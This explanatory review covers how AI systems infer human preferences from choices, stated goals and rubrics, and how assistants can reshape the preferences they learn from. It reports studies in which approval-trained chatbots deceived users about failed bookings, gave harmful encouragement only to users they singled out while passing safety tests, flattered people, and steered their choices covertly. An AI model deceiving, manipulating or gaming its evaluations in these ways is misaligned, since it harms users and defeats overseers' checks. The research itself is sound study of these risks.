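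Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace fixed points for each criterion with a method from educational testing. A network estimates how hard each criterion is to meet and how well it separates good replies from bad ones. This works when all the criteria reflect a single underlying quality. Candor and kindness may not, since a reply can gain one by giving up the other, and then the novelist still has to say which matters more.

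Language models can apply clear criteria very well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the reply that suits a particular user. The best models are right 70–75% of the time without information about the user, partly because many people want the same things, such as advice to talk to their supervisor about a problem at work. Models are right 98–99% of the time when given the user's own criteria. But those criteria also define the correct answer, so the test measures how well models follow written wishes, not whether the wishes express goals.

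People often discover problems with their criteria only when they see them applied. In *iRULER* (2026), participants wrote rubrics for judging text, tried them on writing samples, and rewrote the criteria as they found logical flaws. Other researchers call this "criteria drift," a term that makes it sound like a fault. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects did something similar when they dropped a rule after seeing what it implied.

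Rubrics can also come from people's choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) looks for written principles that explain which of two replies people chose, then has AI annotators test them. One such principle might be "prefer the reply that compliments the user," which could equally describe an impulse or a goal. Because the principle is written down, the user can read it and say whether they endorse it.

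General statements and reasons for particular choices also tend to concern different things. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted keywords in two collections of comments, one in which people explained why they preferred a particular reply and another in which they described how AI systems should behave.

| Theme | Reasons for a particular choice | General statements |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
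| Factual accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

Different people wrote the two sets of comments, so the table doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves. Someone explaining a choice will probably mention only how the replies differed. If both were polite, the person probably won't mention politeness, even if they care about it a lot. A general statement of preferences can include it, but can also include things the person thinks they ought to say.

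The general statements come from the PRISM dataset, which allows a better comparison because the same people also rated replies. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that 1,500 participants from 75 countries wrote a few sentences on how an AI system should behave, then rated replies from several chatbots without seeing the numbers behind the rating scale. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) uses these data to test how people's stated priorities relate to the replies they reward. Participants also rated their reasons for choosing their favorite first reply, but only after the whole conversation. By then they may have been constructing a reason, as people did when they defended photographs they hadn't chosen.

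### A novelist who picks flattery and asks for criticism

Suppose our novelist picks the flattering reply over the critical one 73% of the time. By the formula for clicks, flattery scores 1 point higher. But the novelist has also written, "I want honest criticism, even when it hurts." A language model reads this statement and scores flattery at −1.5 relative to criticism. If w is the weight on the written statement, the combined score for flattery is:

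(1 − w) × 1 + w × (−1.5) = 1 − 2.5w

This reaches zero when w, the weight on the statement, is 0.4. The chatbot should flatter the novelist if w is lower and criticize if it is higher. We can't learn what w should be from the clicks or the statement.

The −1.5 is also an assumption, because the novelist wrote a sentence, not a number. If the language model had scored flattery at −0.5, the statement would need 67% of the weight to prevail. At −4, it would need 20%.

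When Bayes' rule is applied by multiplying the likelihoods of all the signals, as Jeon and colleagues do, a large number of choices can outweigh a considered statement. Suppose the novelist has picked flattery in 73 of 100 choices. Those choices are about 10³¹ times more likely if the true difference is +1 than if it is −1.5, so almost no sentence could outweigh them, however carefully the novelist had considered it.

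The calculation gives this result because it assumes that the clicks and the statement are both evidence of the same reward. If clicks reflect goals plus impulses, the novelist's goals could favor criticism by 1.5 points while the pull of praise adds 2.5 points to flattery:

−1.5 + 2.5 = 1

This explanation fits all 100 clicks exactly as well as the explanation that the novelist wants flattery. A designer who fixes the size of the pull decides the answer in advance, just as a designer who fixes w does.

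The novelist is an invented example, and real preferences for flattery may be weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that the replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. People's strongest preferences for agreement were often in cases where agreeing was appropriate. So some of the novelist's 73% might come from chapters that deserved the praise.

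*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) had people talk to a chatbot without telling them which version it was, then asked whether they would like to use the same one for a future task. People did not prefer a more flattering version to the standard one. Companies may already have adjusted the standard chatbot to the amount of flattery people like, so this result doesn't show that people disliked flattery.

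Showing the novelist the conflict is better than guessing w. They might say that the statement was bravado, or that they click on praise because they are nervous about the book and wish they didn't. They might also add a condition, such as wanting encouragement until the first draft is finished. That would explain both the clicks and the statement, and the system could check it by comparing the novelist's choices before and after finishing the draft. If the novelist says only "I want criticism" and keeps clicking on praise, the system still has to choose a weight.

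### Whose assumptions a language model supplies

Language models may already have the normative assumptions that can't be inferred from behavior. Novels, advice columns and online arguments are full of people interpreting one another, and a model trained on this text can interpret a dieter's "I caved again" as an admission of giving in to temptation, without anyone writing a rule for it.

This improves on trying to list every human bias by hand. It doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, because text is also behavior. A designer who uses the interpretations common in human writing assumes that people's usual judgments about one another are right. That assumption is sensible, and it rules out the absurd explanation that the donut buyer always picks the option they like least. But it helps less where people disagree, as they do about whether pleasure or restraint deserves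 more weight.

Li and colleagues found a sign of this in 2023, when they had GPT-4 play people with various backgrounds. It simulated human answers well on articles and email addresses, but not on the ethics of stealing bread. Today's models are far more capable and might imitate each moral view better, but someone would still need to tell them which view to use when interpreting a particular person.

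A language model may not apply one consistent set of assumptions. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reviews research in which models showed a coherent structure of values only when the prompt described a person to imitate. Another study in the review found that common survey methods for measuring a model's cultural values gave unstable results. If a model's assumptions depend on the prompt, it might call the nightly donut a lapse when asked to act as a dietitian and a harmless comfort when asked to act as a friend.

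The relevant assumptions therefore include those of the people who wrote the training text, the company that later trained the model to behave in certain ways, and whoever wrote the prompt. Li's review also describes a study of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States, whose rules for AI differed from developers' rules. A system that relied on developers' assumptions could misread people in these groups even if it understood their words.

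Sometimes a language model writes the assumptions down. In *ActReview* (2026), which trains a system to review scientific papers, GPT-5.4 compares sample reviews and writes a rubric for each case. The researchers then freeze the rubric before training. In *AdaPRA* (2026), a data science system can also revise the rubrics it receives. In both cases, people can at least read the criteria and object to them, which they can't do with an assumption hidden inside a score. A personal assistant should show its criteria to the user. The donut buyer might accept "eating donuts after work is a lapse" but reject "eating donuts at a party is a lapse."

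### The case for reasons and norms over preferences

Edelman and colleagues think there is a more basic problem than missing weights. They argue that preferences mix values with impulse purchases, social pressure and addiction, and that every attempt to separate these relies on a judgment from outside the preferences. Bernheim and Rangel, for example, set aside choices people make under misleading conditions, but preferences alone don't determine which conditions are misleading. Edelman and colleagues make the same point about meta-preferences.

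They are also dissatisfied with plain written principles, such as the novelist writing "be honest with me." Klingefjord and colleagues show that "honesty" might involve admitting the limits of one's evidence, choosing words that nobody will misunderstand, or speaking from the heart even when it is risky. A chatbot could follow the first of these by hedging every criticism, which is not what the novelist meant.

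Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value," which would impose some structure on what counts as a value and record how each value supports others. Such a model should be able to distinguish a lasting value from a passing fad or an addiction, and a change of mind the person would endorse from one caused by manipulation. Values cards are an early example.

A defender of preferences can reply that thick models need the same outside judgments. Even with a thick model, someone has to decide whether a teenager's devotion to a video game is an addiction or a passion. Edelman and colleagues could accept this and answer that their approach makes such judgments explicit, so people can argue about them. They also concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

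Another reply is that preferences can include reasons if we describe the options in enough detail. The novelist might prefer "praise for a good chapter" to "criticism of a good chapter," but "criticism of a weak chapter" to "praise for a weak chapter." Edelman and colleagues answer that the list of options would become impractically long. De Font-Reaulx instead proposes keeping the numbers but storing them in a network that records which outcomes a person values for the sake of other outcomes.

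Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of satisfying one person's preferences. Everyone with a stake in the role should help negotiate those standards. A good editor criticizes weak chapters, so a chatbot acting as an editor would too, whatever the novelist clicked on. It wouldn't need to know whether the novelist's desire for praise was a goal or an impulse.

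Shared standards can be bad. Everyone in Huckleberry Finn's town could have agreed that a good citizen returns runaway slaves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that Jim, who had escaped slavery, also had a stake in that rule and nobody had asked him. But asking everyone takes time and organization, and Li warns that communities without the means to take part may end up with worse standards.

Roles also leave much for the individual to decide. A good editor still has to find out whether the novelist wants a sad ending, by asking and by noticing which drafts the novelist keeps.

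## AI systems that influence the answers they learn from

An assistant that talks to the donut buyer every day can change what they want as well as learn it. Suppose its developer trains it to earn high satisfaction ratings at the end of each month. The assistant could earn them by helping the buyer walk past the shop. It could also convince the buyer that worrying about sugar is silly, so that they eat a donut every evening and still give a high rating. The training rewards both approaches equally, and the second may be easier.

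*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant may learn to soothe her worries, because that makes her happier than constant encouragement to eat well. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the request might be horrified.

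### Overriding a person's goals

In an appendix to their impossibility proof, Armstrong and Mindermann start with a milder case, in which a system shows people manipulative ads and infers from their purchases that they like the product. The framework of planners and reward functions can describe this mistake because a person's policy covers everything they would do, including under manipulation.

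Their model adds a switch to the person's world. With the switch off, the person rationally pursues their reward function, R. An AI system can turn the switch on and choose a new reward function, R′, and the person then acts as if R′ were their goal. Imagine a donut buyer with no cravings, who walks past the shop until a system turns the switch on and then buys a donut every evening. Three explanations fit this behavior:

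- The buyer is rational throughout, and their goal has changed from health to donuts.
- The system has taken over the buyer's decisions, but by coincidence the buyer's goal has changed to match.
- The buyer's goal is still health, and the system has overridden it.

We would probably choose the last explanation if the system had used a trick, and the first if it had given the buyer a good argument. The purchases are the same in each case, so choosing between the explanations requires a normative assumption.

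Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides a person's reward function R when it puts them in a situation where their behavior loses a lot of reward as measured by R. This definition has no neutral baseline, so a system also overrides R if it could make an irrational person rational and doesn't.

Uncertainty about the person's goals doesn't make a system safe. Suppose it is 95% sure that the buyer would still want health with the switch on, and gives a 5% chance to the buyer's goal really changing. Leaving the buyer alone is worth 10 points either way. With the switch on, a buyer who really wanted donuts would get 100 points, because donuts are easy to supply, and one who still wanted health would get 6. Turning it on is worth, on average:

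0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7

So the system turns the switch on, although it is nearly certain that this makes the buyer worse off. The numbers are invented, but the system can choose R′, so it can look for a goal that is very easy to satisfy and does little harm by the standard of R.

If the person is already irrational, the system can always gain by overriding them. At the very least, it could set R′ equal to R and turn our real donut buyer into someone who pursues health perfectly. Some buyers would be grateful for this, but others would be appalled that nobody had asked them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't yet account for mental integrity or self-determination.

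### Judging before, during or after

Carroll and colleagues allow the person's reward function to change over time. At each moment, the person is in a "cognitive state," which includes their preferences, beliefs and moods. Each state has its own reward function, and the AI system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Each showing is worth −100 by his original standards and +100 by the standards he holds once he is a conspiracy theorist. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 and the system shows him the material twice.

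| Whose standards count | First showing | Second showing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −200 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +100 | +200 |

A system that maximized the first total would leave Bob alone, and one that maximized the last would convert him. Judging moment by moment gives a tie, but a third showing would raise that total to 100, so a system that planned three steps ahead would convert him too. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if permanently changing someone's preferences would allow a higher average reward than is possible without the change, a system that maximizes moment-by-moment reward will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

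Existing training methods roughly match the rows of the table. Recommender systems that learn from clicks score each item by what the user wants at that moment. Chatbot developers usually ask people to compare replies after reading them, which is closer to scoring by what people want at the end. A company that trains a reward model once and then optimizes against it for a long time scores by what people wanted at the start.

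Bob's original standards seem the safest of the three, but using them can trap people in the preferences they started with. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy material, and would convert him again if he recovered. Using the original standards can also push people away from their original preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

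Making the system plan less far ahead helps only sometimes. It would protect Bob if the system judged moment by moment, but a system that judged by the end would still gain from converting him in a single step. Clickbait also attracts clicks immediately, while the loss of trust comes later, so a shortsighted system is *more* likely to use it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages some undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious one lets the system act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, that means doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this rule would often lead to inaction in real situations too. It would be a poor rule for a tutor or a therapist, whose job is partly to change people.

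We can't tell from the numbers which standard to use. If the same table described someone who dreads exercise and comes to love it, many of us would side with the later self.

### What happens when chatbots learn from approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training a chatbot to earn users' approval leads it to manipulate them. They trained a small language model on approval from users simulated by language models. The chatbot learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. It also learned to encourage users who wanted to do something self-destructive and rewarded support, and to leave out the drawbacks when users were undecided about a harmful act.

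These failures make the evidence unreliable in different ways. Users who believe a booking was made when it wasn't still want what they wanted before, but they approve because they are mistaken. Users who get support for a self-destructive wish already had that wish, so the chatbot is encouraging an impulse. Only the undecided users resemble Alice, because the chatbot changed what they did, and the simulation then had them enjoy it and give higher ratings. Williams and colleagues call this last setup unrealistic.

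In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize them from hints about their character, and gave only them this encouragement and everyone else ordinary advice. A company that checked a few dozen conversations at random could easily miss this. Adding safety training did little to reduce the behavior but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

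Later studies have used real people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In the same paper, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or one that was less ready to take their side. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

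*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found no preference for extra flattery. The two results are compatible because the flattering chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' study endorsed people only about as often as commercial chatbots do.

The flattery makes preferences harder to infer because it changed both what people said they wanted and how they rated the chatbot. Someone who says "I don't want to apologize" after the conversation may have wanted to beforehand, and their high rating of the chatbot doesn't reveal the change. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found a similar effect in a rule-discovery task, where a popular chatbot's default answers made people more confident but brought them no closer to the right rule.

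Warning people that a chatbot may be flattering them helps but may not be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models users who update their beliefs perfectly and know that flattery is possible, but not how much to expect. They fall into false certainty much less often than users who suspect nothing, but flattery still makes false certainty more likely.

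Flattery may also change how people feel about the alternatives to a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,400 adults, in which people in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal decisions. If using a chatbot makes talking to friends feel like more work, then the chatbot is part of the reason people say they would rather ask it.

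People can approve of an adviser that is working against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. Some advisers were secretly instructed to promote a worse option and shifted preferences toward it by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems. On the personal problems, 86.5% of people called one of these advisers helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral adviser, so a system that learned from those ratings would barely distinguish between the two.

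Even experts may not mention an AI's influence on their choices. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyze data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. More than half later rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. As in the choice-blindness experiments, their later endorsement was poor evidence of what they would have chosen alone. Their choices weren't necessarily mistakes, though, since both options were reasonable and the agent argued honestly.

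### How far conversation moves people

These studies show that AI can influence people's answers, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

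The small covert effect is reassuring about ordinary use. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. But a system that asks people about their preferences raises the subject itself, with someone who has agreed to discuss it, so this case is closer to the 21-point condition than to the 1-point one. Preferences about a new purchase may also be easier to change than political views.

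In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used 18,978 conversations to measure how strong open persuasion can be. AI moved people's views 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. When the researchers limited AI to messages of human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits.

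This is a practical reason to keep questions short. If an assistant asks the donut buyer about health and adds six paragraphs on nutrition, the buyer's answer will reveal less about what they wanted before. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The distinction is useful, but a buyer who gets 37 claims in 15 minutes can't inspect many of them.

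People's approval isn't a reliable guide to whether an answer is true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), language models argued for or against conspiracy theories, and people found the models that argued for them more informative than the ones that argued against them. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories, and later corrections reversed the models' persuasive effect.

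Much of the influence also fades with time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, and AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Waiting only a month may be too short, since *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained by then. An observer who asks the donut buyer the same question right after a conversation and again months later can learn how much of the first answer was temporary. The part that lasts might still be influence, or the buyer might have learned something.

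Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no sign so far that AI is as persuasive in the real world as it is in experiments. This finding matters more for elections than for personal assistants, which already have their users' attention.

### Keeping the answers independent

The simplest remedy is to learn only from data that the system could not have affected. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong suggests using a person's behavior over the past year to infer what their reward function *was*. The assistant then gains nothing by changing what the donut buyer says next month. But this method judges people by their starting preferences, so it carries the same risk of trapping them. If the buyer learns in March that they have diabetes, the system will keep serving last year's goals. Old data can also reflect other influences, such as a year of donut ads.

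Short, neutral questions, like Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals, let a system follow people's preferences as they change, though even a brief question can favor an answer. Kanwal and Tran argue that eliciting a preference always helps to form it. A company could at least measure this effect by giving different wordings to randomly chosen users. If the answers differed greatly between wordings, the company should place little trust in any of them.

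The company could also use a separate system to question the buyer, one that gains nothing from any particular answer. Kanwal and Tran make a related distinction between what an AI system learns to do and how designers arrange its interactions, including the questions. A separate questioner stops the assistant from choosing leading questions, but the assistant can still spend the month changing what the buyer will say. To detect that, the questioner could interview randomly chosen people who don't have the assistant. If the two groups' answers diverged over time, the assistant would be the likely cause. Because this method compares averages, it could miss a system that influenced only 2% of its users.

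It also can't show whether the influence was bad, since even a good health assistant should make its users differ from other people. To judge that, we need to know which kinds of influence people accept. The donut buyer might say, "Tell me what sugar does to my body, and remind me of my plans, but don't shame me in front of my friends, and don't talk me out of caring."

That is a meta-preference, because it concerns how the buyer's preferences may change. Carroll and colleagues' model can't express it directly, since its reward functions rate what happens in each state, not the change from one state to another. They suggest adding ratings for those changes. If Bob assigned a penalty of 300 to becoming a conspiracy theorist through material he hadn't asked for, the total by his final standards would fall from +200 to −100, and even a system that used those standards would leave him alone.

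But someone has to decide whether Bob sets the cost before or after his preferences change. Afterward, he may set it at zero and thank the system. Kanwal and Tran treat meta-preferences as limits on how a system may change a person. One of these limits is that the person must endorse the result from their new standpoint. An assistant could pass that test by changing the person's standpoint, so they also propose limits on manipulation. Armstrong hoped that an AI system could resolve changes in preferences by working out people's meta-preferences about those changes, but he warned that the system's choice of questions could influence which meta-preferences people endorsed.

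People can reduce this problem by stating their limits, and how those limits may be revised, before a system starts to influence them. The donut buyer might require a week's delay and a conversation with a friend before the assistant accepts a new goal. It may also help to ask people about a system's methods rather than its results. Bob's conversion changed his views on conspiracy theories, but he might object to being deceived both before and after it. The converted Bob could object only if someone told him what the system had done, and most of the specialists who followed a coin flip never mentioned the agent that had steered them.
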